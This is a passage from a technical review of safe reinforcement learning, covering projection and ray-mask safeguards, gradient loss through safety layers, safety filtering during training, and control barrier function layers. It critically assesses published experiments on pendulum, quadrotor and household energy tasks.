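| Linear ray mask | (0.75, 0.15) | (−0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | (0.94, 0.19) | (−0.19, 0) | (0.69, 0) |

Full rank guarantees that the gradient is not zero, but the gradient can still be too small to use. If the safe box were only $[-0.2,\,0.2]^2$ and the policy proposed $(1,\,0)$, the linear mask would still pass on a tenth of the gradient. The hyperbolic mask would pass on about 0.02%, which in practice is hardly better than boundary projection.

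A penalty on the correction can also strengthen these gradients, but with a ray mask it biases the policy. The correction is zero only at the centre, so the penalty pulls every proposal inwards, including safe ones. If the best value of the first component is 0.8 and the loss is the squared distance from it, the minimum of the combined loss with the linear mask and $c=0.1$ is at $0.8/1.1$, or about 0.73.

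### Replacing the Jacobian with the identity

The *passthrough* variant of the ray mask executes the same safe action but replaces $\partial a_s/\partial a$ with the identity matrix in the backward pass, as if the safeguard had done nothing. This avoids computing the true derivative, and the gradient $(-1,\,0)$ reaches the policy unchanged. In the example, the unchanged gradient doubles the policy's step, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

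If the best action is safe, the substitution does little harm. The gradient is zero once the executed action is the best one, and with the linear mask in the example it points in the correct direction everywhere. If the best action is unsafe, the executed action cannot reach it. The gradient then keeps pushing the proposed action outwards until that action meets the feasible limit, and the policy may stop at the wrong place.

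According to Walter and colleagues, training stops where the line from the centre to the best action crosses the safe boundary. For a best action of $(1.5,\,0.3)$, that point is $(1,\,0.2)$, but the nearest safe action is $(1,\,0.3)$. Where training actually stops also depends on how the policy limits its output. If each component is clipped separately at 2, the proposal moves along the edge of the feasible box to $(2,\,0.6)$, which the mask maps to the correct action, $(1,\,0.3)$.

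This good outcome depends on the two boxes having the same shape. Suppose instead that the safe set is the diamond $|a_1|+|a_2|\le1$, the best action is $(1.2,\,0.6)$, and the loss is the squared distance from that action. The best safe action is then $(0.8,\,0.2)$, with a loss of 0.32. Under passthrough, both components of the proposal keep growing until they reach the corner $(2,\,2)$, which the mask maps to $(0.5,\,0.5)$, where the loss is 0.50. The mask's true Jacobian would account for the slanted boundary and lead to the best safe action.

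### Approximating the safe centre

A ray mask needs the centre of the safe action set. If the designer specifies this set directly as a zonotope, the centre is known and the mask only requires a linear program to find the distance to the safe boundary. If the set follows from constraints on the next state, its centre is unknown, and Walter and colleagues offer two ways to approximate it.

The *zonotopic* approximation fits a zonotope inside the safe action set and uses its centre. It draws generator directions at random, then solves a conic program for the centre and generator lengths that maximise the product of the lengths. The constraints keep the zonotope inside the feasible set and every resulting next state inside the safe state set. The product of the lengths is proportional to the volume only if the generators are perpendicular. They cannot all be perpendicular when there are more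 generators than action components, and the method then favours round shapes even where the safe action set is elongated. A conic program is more general than a quadratic program and usually takes more computation to solve.

The *orthogonal* approximation projects the proposal onto the boundary of the safe set, then continues in the same direction to the opposite side and uses the midpoint as the centre. For $(1.5,\,0.3)$, the line enters the box at $(1,\,0.3)$ and leaves it at $(-1,\,0.3)$, so the centre is $(0,\,0.3)$. This requires solving only one quadratic program and one linear program.

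A safe proposal has no projection direction, so the orthogonal method does not change safe actions. The safeguard therefore intervenes less often, but its output jumps at the boundary of the safe set. With the linear mask, a proposal of $(0.999,\,0.3)$ is unchanged, while $(1.001,\,0.3)$ moves to about $(0.5,\,0.3)$. Analytic gradients cannot capture this jump, for the same reason that they do not capture the height bonus in the earlier quadrotor example. The zonotopic version avoids the jump by applying one formula to both safe and unsafe proposals.

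### Projection and optimality

Differentiating through the projection lets the policy find the best safe action, even though the gradient is missing some directions. Projecting a policy only after training generally does not, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) showed for Q-learning. Q-learning learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, then picks the action with the lowest value.

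Suppose that in the current state

$$Q(a)=e_1^2+e_1e_2+e_2^2,\qquad e_1=a_1-1.5,\quad e_2=a_2-0.3 .$$

The lowest value is at $(1.5,\,0.3)$, which is unsafe. Projection gives $(1,\,0.3)$, with a value of 0.25, but $(1,\,0.55)$ is also safe and has a lower value of 0.1875. The nearest safe action is not the best one because distance in the action space ignores how the two components interact. Gros and colleagues recommend minimising $Q$ directly over the safe set instead. They prove that this is optimal if $Q$ is correct for all safe actions, but when $Q$ is a neural network, it usually requires solving a non-convex problem at every step.

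For policies that output a single action without randomness, Gros and colleagues keep the projection and correct the gradient. The gradient of the projected policy equals the gradient of the original policy multiplied by

$$M=N\,(N^\top HN)^{-1}N^\top .$$

The columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions along the active constraints, and $H$ describes how they curve. For flat constraints, $H$ is the identity and $M=NN^\top$, which in the box example is again the matrix with diagonal $(0,\,1)$. If the safe set were a disc of radius 1 and the proposal were $(1.5,\,0)$, the diagonal of $M$ would be $(0,\,\tfrac23)$, because moving the proposal sideways moves its projection onto the circle by only two thirds as much. The derivation requires the active constraints to be independent and the projection to have a well-behaved minimum.

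With this correction, the policy in the cost example improves. At $(1,\,0.3)$ the cost has a slope of −0.5 in the second component, which $M$ passes on unchanged. Training therefore raises the second component until the machine executes $(1,\,0.55)$. Losing the gradient in the first component is harmless here because the constraint prevents any improvement in that direction, but it does harm when the better action lies inside the safe set.

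### Action aliasing

The underlying problem is that the projection sends many unsafe proposals to the same safe action, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls *action aliasing*. In the box example, every proposal from $(1,\,0.3)$ to $(2,\,0.3)$ leads to $(1,\,0.3)$, and a square of proposals leads to the corner $(1,\,1)$. Proposals that lead to the same safe action produce the same reward and the same distribution of next states, however far they are from being safe.

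The paper compares two ways of combining a projection with sampling-based learning. The first makes the safeguard part of the environment, whose dynamics are unknown to the algorithm. The critic learns the value of proposed actions, and the algorithm stays unchanged. The second makes the safeguard the last layer of the policy, so the critic learns the value of safe actions only, and the gradient passes through the safeguard's Jacobian.

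Both arrangements have the same optimal value function, so neither limits what the best policy can achieve. Markgraf and colleagues prove this by observing that both follow the same chain from state to proposed action to safe action to next state, and differ only in where the chain is divided. The projection can also produce every safe action, so every safe policy has a counterpart among the policies that propose actions freely.

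For some algorithms, even the training updates are identical. This is true of A2C, a relative of PPO with a random policy and a critic that rates only states. Projecting a random policy concentrates some of its probability on the boundary, so the safe action has no ordinary probability density to differentiate. Markgraf and colleagues report that Gros and colleagues had already found an unbiased gradient estimate that uses the probability of the proposed action and the value of the safe one. The environment-side algorithm computes the same estimate.

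The environment side and the policy side differ for deterministic policies, which improve by following the gradient of a critic that rates actions. On the environment side, a perfect critic gives the same value to all proposals with the same projection, so its gradient is zero in the directions along which the projection stays the same. An imperfect critic may still have a gradient that points the right way, because neural networks tend to smooth the edges of flat regions. On the policy side, the critic's gradient is correct inside the safe set, but the safeguard's Jacobian removes the component in those directions, however accurate the critic is. Aliasing should therefore harm the policy side more.

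Markgraf and colleagues tested this with TD3, a sampling-based algorithm with such a policy. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and a planar quadrotor, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and running a house's battery and heat pump. They trained each variant seven times. They also tried three penalties, each with four weights between 0.1 and 2. The environment-side penalty subtracts the weighted squared correction from the reward. One policy-side penalty adds the same quantity directly to the policy's loss, like the penalty with $c$ above.

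The other policy-side variant, which is new, trains a second network, the *penalty critic*, to predict the discounted sum of all future corrections. The policy update combines the reward critic's gradient, which passes through the safeguard, with a gradient that bypasses the safeguard and lowers the penalty critic's prediction. A direct penalty depends only on the current correction and can move a proposed action no further than the boundary of the safe set. The penalty critic also accounts for whether an action leads to states that need further corrections, so it can move proposed actions into the interior of the set.

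The table shows mean returns in operation, where higher is better. For each penalty it lists the best of the four weights.

| Task | Environment side | with reward penalty | Policy side | with direct penalty | with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
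| House energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a penalty, the policy side was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and several of its training runs failed to converge. On the quadrotor, the safeguard corrected the policy about 200 times per flight, so the policy had settled outside the safe set. Both policy-side penalties improved results on all four tasks. The direct penalty was better for navigation, where the shortest path runs along the obstacles and the best safe action usually lies on the boundary. The penalty critic was better on the other three tasks, where safety and reward mostly align.

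These differences are less certain than they appear in the table. The standard deviations range from about 5 to 23, and choosing the best weight from the final results makes every penalised variant look better than it is, especially on the policy side, where there were two kinds of penalty to choose from. The paper's statistical tests support the weaker claim that one of the two repaired policy-side versions always performed at least as well as the penalised environment side.

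Without a penalty, A2C achieved equal returns on both sides, as the theory predicts. The penalty weight also mattered. On the pendulum, a reward penalty with weight 0.5 improved the return from −177 to −25. In the navigation task, where the unpenalised policy was already good, a weight of 2 lowered the return from −19 to −56.

Training on the policy side also took between 3.6 and 12.5 times as long as on the environment side, mostly because of the time CVXPYLayers takes to compute derivatives. The increase was smallest for the navigation task, since its safeguard only checks whether a point lies in a set. In the other three tasks, the safeguard checks whether one zonotope lies inside another. The increase was largest for the quadrotor and the house, which have more state variables and action components than the pendulum.

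Analytic policy gradients do not offer the same choice. Even if a designer treats the safeguard as part of a differentiable simulator, the chain rule contains the same Jacobian, with the same missing directions. The policy-side results are therefore the relevant ones, although they come from sampling-based algorithms. SHAC may have less need for a penalty critic than TD3, because if it backpropagates the direct penalty through the whole window, as it does the reward, the gradient for an early action also accounts for the later corrections that action causes within the window.

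## Experiments that combine safeguards with analytic gradients

Walter and colleagues trained SHAC, the short-window algorithm that differentiates through the simulator, with boundary projection and the ray mask as safeguards, and tested two hypotheses. The first was that, with a safeguard in place, SHAC reaches higher returns than PPO and SAC from fewer simulated steps. The second was that SHAC with one of their modified safeguards learns policies at least as good as those it learns without a safeguard in the same number of steps.

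### Three simulated tasks

The pendulum has two state variables, its angle and angular velocity, and one action, a torque. The controller must keep the pendulum upright, and the safe set contains states from which it can do so.

The two-dimensional quadrotor has six state variables and two actions, thrust and roll angle. It must hover where it started, tilting by at most 15 degrees and moving no faster than 0.8 m/s sideways and 1 m/s vertically. According to the published formula, the reward also penalizes thrust, so even a perfect hover gives a reward of about −1.9 per step, and no policy can be expected to achieve a return near zero.

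In the household task, the policy sets the power of a battery and a heat pump. It should keep the electricity bill low and the rooms close to a chosen temperature, and the indoor temperature must stay between 18 and 24 degrees. The task has three state variables, but the policy receives 23 numbers, including current values and forecasts of the outdoor temperature, solar output, demand and electricity price. The penalty at each step includes 100 times the squared temperature error, so an error of one degree probably outweighs the electricity bill.

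Walter and colleagues ran every combination with ten random seeds. They tuned hyperparameters, such as learning rates, only for training without safeguards and reused them for the safeguarded runs, which if anything puts those runs at a disadvantage. For PPO and SAC, the safeguard was part of the environment. A run's step count is the number of steps it took to come within 5% of its final return. Runs that did not converge within the training budget count as stuck, and the averages exclude them.

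### Returns and steps

The table gives the mean return and, in brackets, the mean number of steps in thousands. The ray mask is linear and uses the zonotopic centre, and neither safeguard has a penalty on corrections.

| Task | Safeguard | SHAC | SAC | PPO | Stuck runs out of 10 (SHAC, SAC, PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | none | −8 (13) | −14 (9) | −596 (82) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Pendulum | projection | −8 (23) | −1,083 (3) | −10 (80) | 2, 0, 0 |
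| Pendulum | ray mask | −8 (27) | −424 (3) | −12 (76) | 0, 0, 0 |
| Quadrotor | none | −157 (20) | −1,046 (81) | −1,710 (81) | 0, 0, 0 |
| Quadrotor | projection | −333 (46) | −338 (110) | −402 (119) | 0, 0, 0 |
| Quadrotor | ray mask | −251 (67) | −377 (80) | −379 (128) | 0, 0, 0 |
| Energy system | none | −114,164 (260) | −5,225 (675) | −2,739 (749) | 1, 0, 2 |
| Energy system | projection | −89,167 (367) | −150,179 (491) | −2,293 (662) | 0, 0, 3 |
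| Energy system | ray mask | −8,793 (709) | −1,843 (356) | −339,006 (548) | 0, 0, 0 |

On the quadrotor without a safeguard, SHAC performed far better than the other algorithms and was the only one that balanced consistently with little effort. Safeguards reduced this lead because PPO and SAC improved greatly while SHAC got worse. PPO and SAC probably improved because staying safe and balancing are nearly the same task here, so the safeguard guides exploration. With the ray mask, SHAC still performed clearly better than the others, and its 95% confidence interval of −307 to −197 does not overlap with SAC's. With the projection, SHAC and SAC reached about the same final performance, although SHAC needed fewer than half as many steps.

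Some of the step counts are misleading. On the safeguarded pendulum, SAC was nearly optimal at the first evaluation and then diverged. Its final return was so poor that the first evaluation already counted as convergence, which gave it a step count of only 2,504. Without a safeguard, all ten PPO runs on the pendulum reached their final level at exactly 81,600 steps, which suggests that the training budget ran out while they were still improving.

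The averages can also hide large differences between seeds. The confidence interval for PPO's return on the unsafeguarded pendulum extends to +300, although the reward in this task can never be positive. A bootstrap interval that mirrors the resampled values around the mean can produce a positive upper limit when a few runs are much worse than the rest. The mean of −596 therefore probably reflects a few failed seeds more than typical performance.

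Walter and colleagues conclude that the results support their first hypothesis. This is fair for the two balancing tasks, but the energy system results contradict the hypothesis. SHAC's return there was about 39 times as negative as PPO's with the projection and nearly five times as negative as SAC's with the ray mask, where SHAC also needed twice as many steps as SAC. They say in SHAC's favour that safeguards narrowed the gap, which is true of the ray mask but is a weaker claim than the hypothesis.

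### Why the energy system reverses the order

Walter and colleagues attribute SHAC's failure on the energy system to noise. They argue that random weather probably disrupts the analytic gradient and that SHAC's smooth critic may approximate the true reward poorly. PPO does not depend on a smooth approximation and benefits from the large number of steps available in this task.

The explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments did not vary the noise. The household model is linear and the outdoor temperature is added to the state, so it does not change the Jacobians of the dynamics. It affects the gradient through the reward, whose slope changes by 200 for every degree of indoor temperature, and this could make the gradient vary widely. But the policy receives the outdoor temperature and its forecast as inputs, so part of the noise is predictable.

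Delayed effects may also matter. Charging the battery costs money now and saves money hours later. If the savings come after SHAC's window ends, the gradient depends on the critic. An experiment with milder weather, a longer window or a smaller weight on the temperature error could distinguish between these explanations. Smoothness alone does not explain the pattern, because all three systems have smooth dynamics and the household model is the simplest of them.

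The safeguards' effects on this task are also hard to explain. The ray mask improved SHAC's return about thirteenfold but made PPO's more than a hundred times worse. Walter and colleagues suggest that the mask's weaker gradients stabilise SHAC but slow PPO's learning. Both effects are equivalent to changing the learning rate, which they had tuned only for training without safeguards. PPO might therefore recover with a different learning rate, so the ranking of the two algorithms with the ray mask may be weak evidence about the algorithms themselves.

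### What the modified safeguards recover

The unmodified safeguards reduced SHAC's return on the quadrotor from −157 to −333 with the projection and to −251 with the ray mask. Neither confidence interval overlaps with that of unsafeguarded training. This may be because the safe set excludes the best behaviour or because the safeguard weakens or removes the gradient.

Projection with a penalty on corrections helps decide between them. It enforces the same safe set, yet Walter and colleagues report that it performs on par with unsafeguarded training. The quadrotor can therefore hover well without leaving the safe set, and the lost gradient caused most of the drop in performance.

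The other modifications gave mixed results:

- The linear ray mask with a penalty learned faster on the quadrotor than the plain mask, but still more slowly than SHAC without a safeguard.
- The passthrough ray mask, which replaces the safeguard's Jacobian with the identity, closed the gap on the quadrotor. On the energy system, where the best action is sometimes unsafe, its gradient can be wrong and stall learning.
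- The hyperbolic ray mask without a penalty did significantly worse than the projection on both balancing tasks. Walter and colleagues had not expected this and suspect that its gradient is too small for unsafe actions.
- The hyperbolic mask with a penalty gave the best result of any safeguard on the quadrotor. On the pendulum, one slow run spoiled its average.

On the energy system, every ray mask outperformed training without a safeguard. Walter and colleagues give the returns of the modified variants only as learning curves, so the sizes of these differences are less certain than those in the table.

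### Testing the claim of no lost performance

The abstract describes the result as "safeguarded training without compromising performance". This holds for the final return if one chooses a suitable safeguard for each task, but on the quadrotor it does not hold for every safeguard. It also does not hold for learning speed. On the pendulum, SHAC reached the same return of −8 with every safeguard in the table, but took about twice as many steps as without one.

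The averages exclude runs that got stuck. Without a safeguard, two of SHAC's 30 runs across the three tasks got stuck. The unmodified projection also had two stuck runs, while the penalised projection and the plain hyperbolic mask had one each. The passthrough mask had five, spread over all three tasks, so its good result on the quadrotor is an average over nine seeds. The linear ray mask, with or without a penalty, and the penalised hyperbolic mask had none.

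Leaving these runs out can hide most of the performance lost to a safeguard. If every stuck pendulum run had ended with a return of −1,000, close to SAC's result with the projection, the average over all ten SHAC runs would be −107 without a safeguard, −206 with the projection and −8 with the ray mask. With the stuck runs left out, the average is −8 in all three cases.

However, a difference of one or two stuck runs in ten could easily be chance. Even a variant with no failures in ten runs could have a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. Some evidence suggests that the projection's failures are avoidable. Stuck runs needed more corrections than successful ones, so Walter and colleagues suspect that the penalty they used was too weak, but they had no time to test a stronger one.

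The penalised hyperbolic mask is the single safeguard that comes closest to supporting the claim. It had no stuck runs, performed best on the quadrotor and improved on unsafeguarded SHAC in the energy system. But it is one of seven variants, and picking it after seeing the results makes it look somewhat better than it would in a new test.

### Smoothness and rare intervention

The zonotopic approximation of the safe centre is smoother than the orthogonal one, which intervenes less often but jumps at the safe boundary.

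| Task | Return, zonotopic | Return, orthogonal | Steps, zonotopic | Steps, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −8 | −8 | 27,392 | 30,208 |
| Quadrotor | −251 | −432 | 67,148 | 31,372 |
| Energy system | −8,793 | −79,594 | 709,280 | 109,560 |

The orthogonal version had low step counts on the last two tasks because its runs settled early on worse policies. Walter and colleagues conclude that smoothness matters more for learning than intervening rarely.

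The pendulum gives the cleanest comparison because both methods find the exact centre of a one-dimensional set. Their returns on this task are equal, and the confidence intervals for the steps overlap widely. On the other tasks, their centres can also differ, so the jump may not explain the whole difference.

### The cost in computing time

Walter and colleagues timed 10,000 training steps on the pendulum and compared each algorithm with its own unsafeguarded version.

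| Safeguard | SHAC | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary projection | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Ray mask | 9.9 | 8.1 | 7.5 |

The ray mask takes nearly twice as long as the projection because it must approximate the centre and then find the distance to the boundary. SHAC slows down by a larger factor than the other algorithms because it must store and differentiate the safeguard's computations.

On the pendulum, safeguards slow SHAC further because it also needs more steps. Reaching a return of −8 took about 1.8 times as many steps with the projection and 2.1 times as many with the ray mask as without a safeguard. If the time per step stays constant, training takes about 9 times as long with the projection and 21 times as long with the ray mask. We cannot tell from the timings whether safeguarded SHAC is faster than safeguarded PPO in seconds, because each column has a different baseline.

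The pendulum is also the smallest of the three systems, and the timings reported by Markgraf and colleagues suggest the slowdown could be worse on larger systems.

General-purpose software accounts for much of the computation time. Walter and colleagues point to a newer solver that runs on graphics processors and a tool that generates specialised C code, but report no timings for either. Markgraf and colleagues add that a designer can often split a large system into smaller safety problems and solve them in parallel.

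Adding a safeguard just to save simulation steps is worthwhile only if the simulation takes a lot of compute or the safe set contains useful information about the task. Walter and colleagues make the same point.

### What these experiments leave out

All of the experiments were in simulation, and none involved contact. The largest system has six state variables and two actions. A robot arm with seven joints has at least 14 state variables, and the results don't show how the returns or the computing time would scale to it.

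The target in the balancing tasks lies inside the safe set, as it does in the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, and this placement favours any safeguard that pushes actions inwards. The project page of Walter and colleagues lists a navigation task as a further test, but still had no results for it in late 2025.

Walter and colleagues also report no results for a SHAC policy trained without a safeguard and then given one, so their experiments do not show whether safeguarding during training is better than adding a safeguard afterwards. The unsafeguarded quadrotor's return of −157 is a demanding benchmark, but it comes from a policy that is not provably safe.

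### Filtering during training or only in operation

*Safety Filtering While Training* makes this comparison for PPO. The task is to fly a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor with twelve state variables and four rotor thrusts, along a figure eight in five seconds. The permitted region is 5% smaller than the figure, so following the figure exactly would be unsafe. Before each action, the filter plans 20 steps ahead and changes the action as little as possible while ensuring that the drone can still reach a safe terminal set.

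One group of policies trained without the filter, some with a penalty for each violation. Another group trained behind the filter and started each flight only from states that the filter could certify as safe. This group's penalty was proportional to the squared size of each of the filter's corrections. Each variant had five seeds. The table gives the main results, and the maximum possible return is 250.

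| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Unsafe steps in training | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |

Training behind the filter improved the filtered return by 7% over the plain baseline, but by only 2% over the baseline with a well-chosen penalty. The standard deviations are around 14, so the smaller gain is uncertain. These results partly support the advice to use soft penalties during training and a hard filter only in operation. Part of the gain also comes from starting each flight in a certified state, which improved the return and sped up learning considerably.

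The filtered runs passed a return of 200 after 2.5 times fewer steps than the plain baseline, but each step took about five times as long, so they needed roughly twice the computing time. In a slower, more realistic simulation of the same drone, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step, so the savings in steps would matter much more there.

The third row shows that a policy can come to depend strongly on its filter. With a correction weight of 1, removing the filter cut the return from 214 to 31. With a weight of 10, the average return stayed the same, but the unfiltered flights still violated the constraints. The small share of unsafe steps during training occurred because the filter treated the constraints as soft. This ensured that its optimisation problem always had a solution, but it also weakens the filter's guarantee.

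Tests on a real Crazyflie gave similar results. Out of a maximum return of 375, the policies scored 264 after plain training, 312 after training with a violation penalty and 316 after training behind the filter with a correction weight of 1. These flights are better evidence of performance than of provable safety, because the assumed disturbance set did not cover all the disturbances already observed. The largest recorded model error was 0.127, but the filter assumed a bound of 0.052 because the data contained many outliers.

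*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tests its theorem with SAC on two benchmark tasks, Goal and Circle. Policies trained with two different filters performed as well as policies trained without constraints, and sometimes better. On Goal, constrained policy optimisation, a method that limits expected cost, achieved a substantially lower return with the same amount of training. The filters also sped up learning, more on Circle than on Goal.

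These results come from an algorithm that treats the safeguard as part of an unknown environment, so they do not carry over directly to SHAC, whose gradient must pass through the safeguard.

Markgraf and colleagues' comparison of projection methods closely follows up on the SHAC study and shares two authors with it. The comparison found the same weakness in the unmodified projection, but it cannot replicate the SHAC study's returns because it does not use SHAC or differentiate through the dynamics.

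Those experiments also show that a policy with a better return is not necessarily safer without the safeguard. The strongest direct penalty improved TD3's return on the quadrotor, but the safeguard still corrected about 193 actions per flight, hardly fewer than without the penalty. The penalty critic at the same weight reduced the corrections to 135, but that policy still needed the safeguard for most of the flight.

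## Control barrier function layers trained through the dynamics

The safeguards of Walter and colleagues check whether a set of next states lies inside an invariant set. A control barrier function replaces this check with a single inequality per obstacle. The optimisation problem is then small enough to solve and differentiate many times during training, but the basic theorem behind it assumes that control is applied continuously in time and that there is no disturbance.

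### The barrier condition

The theory applies to *control-affine* systems, in which the input $u$ enters the equations of motion linearly:

$$\dot x=f(x)+G(x)u .$$

The designer describes the safe set by a differentiable function $h$ that is non-negative exactly on that set. For a round pillar, $h$ could be the squared distance from its centre minus the squared radius. The designer also chooses a continuous, strictly increasing function $\alpha$ with $\alpha(0)=0$. The *barrier condition* is

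$$\dot h+\alpha(h)\ge0,\qquad \dot h=\nabla h(x)^\top f(x)+\nabla h(x)^\top G(x)u .$$

The function $h$ can fall quickly far inside the safe set but cannot fall at the boundary, where $\alpha(h)=0$. It is a control barrier function if, at every state, some input within the machine's limits satisfies this inequality.

If a controller satisfies the condition everywhere, a system that starts in the safe set stays there, a property called *forward invariance*. For $\alpha(h)=\kappa h$ with a positive constant $\kappa$, this follows because $\dot h\ge-\kappa h$ implies $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-\kappa t}$, which never becomes negative. Kamaldar (2026), in *Extracting exact Lie derivatives without backpropagation*, states the theorem for controllers that are locally Lipschitz continuous, which rules out jumps, and requires the inequality both inside and outside the safe set. Checking it only inside is not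 always enough. For example, with $\dot x=1$, $h=-x^3$ and $\alpha(h)=3h^{2/3}$ for $h\ge0$, the inequality holds for every $x\le0$, yet the system crosses the boundary at zero and leaves the safe set.

To correct a policy's proposal $u_\theta(x)$, the safeguard solves a quadratic program at each control step:

$$u^\star=\arg\min_u\;\tfrac12\lVert u-u_\theta(x)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h^\top f+\nabla h^\top G\,u+\alpha(h)\ge0 .$$

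This safeguard is a boundary projection, so it has the same loss of gradient for corrected proposals. For example, let $\dot x=u$, $h=1-x$ and $\alpha(h)=2h$. Then $\dot h=-u$, and the condition becomes $u\le2(1-x)$. At $x=0.8$ the limit is 0.4, so the safeguard reduces a proposal of 1 to 0.4.

If the input is an acceleration, it does not appear in the first derivative of a distance $h$, so a *high-order* control barrier function applies the construction twice. It defines $h_1=\dot h+\alpha_1(h)$ and imposes $\dot h_1+\alpha_2(h_1)\ge0$, which contains the acceleration. The system must start with both $h\ge0$ and $h_1\ge0$.

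### The gap between control steps

A digital controller computes an input and holds it until the next step. In the example, holding an input of 0.4 for 0.1 seconds takes the state from 0.8 to 0.84. Holding it for 0.6 seconds takes the state to 1.04, outside the safe set. If the controller always uses the largest permitted input, each step multiplies the distance to the boundary, $1-x$, by $1-2\Delta t$, so any step longer than half a second crosses the boundary.

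Even the short step violates the theorem's hypothesis, because at $x=0.84$ the limit has fallen to 0.32 while the machine is still applying 0.4. The state remains safe, but showing this requires a separate proof.

One such proof adds a margin to the barrier condition. A held positive input lowers $\dot h+\alpha(h)$ at the rate $2u$, so the condition holds throughout the step if the controller requires $-u+2(1-x)\ge2u\,\Delta t$ at the start. With $\Delta t=0.6$, the limit on $u$ at $x=0.8$ becomes about 0.18, and the state ends the step at 0.91. For a general system, the designer needs a proven bound on how fast $\dot h+\alpha(h)$ can change during a step. Kamaldar cites 2024 work by Garg and colleagues on such extensions for sampled control and disturbances.

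### A quadratic program at every step

Li, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, train policies behind this kind of safeguard with analytic gradients. The policy minimises a running cost plus a terminal cost, averaged over random starting states:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{x_0}\Big[\int_0^T L(t,x,u^\star)\,dt+\omega\,G_T(x(T))\Big].$$

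Here $L$ penalises large inputs and, in some tasks, high speed, while $G_T$ measures the distance from the target. Training uses no critic, and the gradient runs through the whole 50-step trajectory.

With 32 trajectories, each parameter update requires solving and differentiating 1,600 quadratic programs. Implicit differentiation requires solving a linear system for each one. These systems can be ill-conditioned, meaning that small numerical errors cause large errors in the solution, and backpropagation carries those errors through all earlier steps. Li and colleagues report that previous work of this kind typically handled at most 16 state variables.

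To solve the programs, they use *Davis-Yin splitting*, which breaks a problem into projections that are easy to compute. Write the barrier constraints as $Au\le b$ and add a slack variable $s$ for each, so that $Au+s=b$ and $s\ge0$. Projecting onto $s\ge0$ means replacing negative slacks with zero, and projecting onto the equation has a closed formula. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are these two projections, $y=(u,s)$, and $Q$ picks out the control from $y$, one iteration is

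$$T(y)=y-P_1(y)+P_2\big(2P_1(y)-y-\zeta Q^\top(QP_1(y)-u_\theta)\big).$$

The step size $\zeta$ is between 0 and 1. In the scalar example, the control starts at the proposed value of 1 with zero slack. With $\zeta=0.5$, it moves to 0.70, 0.475, 0.38 and 0.37, then settles at 0.4. Stopping after two iterations would give 0.475, which is above the limit. Li and colleagues stop at a tolerance of 0.005 or after 5,000 iterations, so the executed control satisfies the constraint only approximately unless the designer adds a margin.

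### Jacobian-free backpropagation

At the solution, another iteration changes nothing, so $y^\star=T(y^\star)$. Differentiating this equation gives

$$\frac{dy^\star}{d\theta}=\Big(I-\frac{\partial T}{\partial y}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial T}{\partial\theta}\;\approx\;\frac{\partial T}{\partial\theta}.$$

*Jacobian-free backpropagation* is the approximation on the right, which replaces the inverse matrix with the identity. The program runs the iterations without recording them, then records one more and differentiates only that one.

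For $m$ controls, $c$ constraints and $p$ network parameters, Li and colleagues give the change in cost per time step as

$$O\big((m+c)^3+(m+c)^2p\big)\;\longrightarrow\;O\big((m+c)\,p\big).$$

The ratio is about 700 for the paper's largest task, which has 400 controls, 300 constraints and 604,432 parameters. The left formula applies when the program forms the full Jacobian. Ordinary backpropagation computes only the Jacobian's product with one vector. This avoids the term $(m+c)^2p$, but the program must still solve the linear system, which takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of $m+c$.

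The approximation also changes what the policy learns from a corrected action. In the scalar example, the exact derivative of the executed control with respect to the proposal is 0 above the limit and 1 below it. The Jacobian-free derivative is 0.25 in both cases. For several controls, working out the last iteration gives the matrix

$$\zeta\,(I+A^\top A)^{-1},$$

which is always invertible. The policy therefore receives a signal in directions that exact differentiation of the projection removes, much as with the passthrough ray mask. If the policy proposes 1 and the best control is 0.2, the approximate gradient lowers the proposal, whereas the exact gradient is zero. If the best control lies beyond the limit, the gradient keeps pushing the proposal outwards. With several constraints it can even point the wrong way, because $A$ also contains constraints that are not currently active.

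### The convergence theorem

Li and colleagues prove that training with this approximate gradient approaches a stationary point, where zero belongs to the generalised derivative of the expected cost. The theorem assumes that training follows the average gradient continuously, but the experiments use the Adam optimiser, which takes discrete steps with gradients from random batches.

The main assumptions are:

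- The rows of $A$ are linearly independent in every state.
- States and parameters stay in bounded, closed sets, and the cost and the filtered control vary regularly enough.
- The policy's Jacobian is well conditioned, and the slack variables contribute little to the mismatch between the exact and the approximate gradient.
- The gradients do not vary too much between starting states or over time.

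The independence assumption fails in one of the paper's systems, where each agent has two controls and three obstacles. The three constraints give three vectors in a plane, which are always linearly dependent. This may matter little in practice, since the iteration probably loses its convergence guarantee only where all three constraints are active at once.

The assumptions on the slack variables cause a more serious problem. Together with those on the variance, they imply that the exact and approximate gradients have a strictly positive inner product at every state, for any non-zero derivative of the cost with respect to the control. This cannot hold when a constraint is active, because the projection removes a derivative that is perpendicular to the constraint boundary, making both the exact gradient and the inner product zero. In the scalar example, this happens for every proposal above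 the limit. Read literally, the theorem therefore covers only policies whose proposals the safeguard never has to correct.

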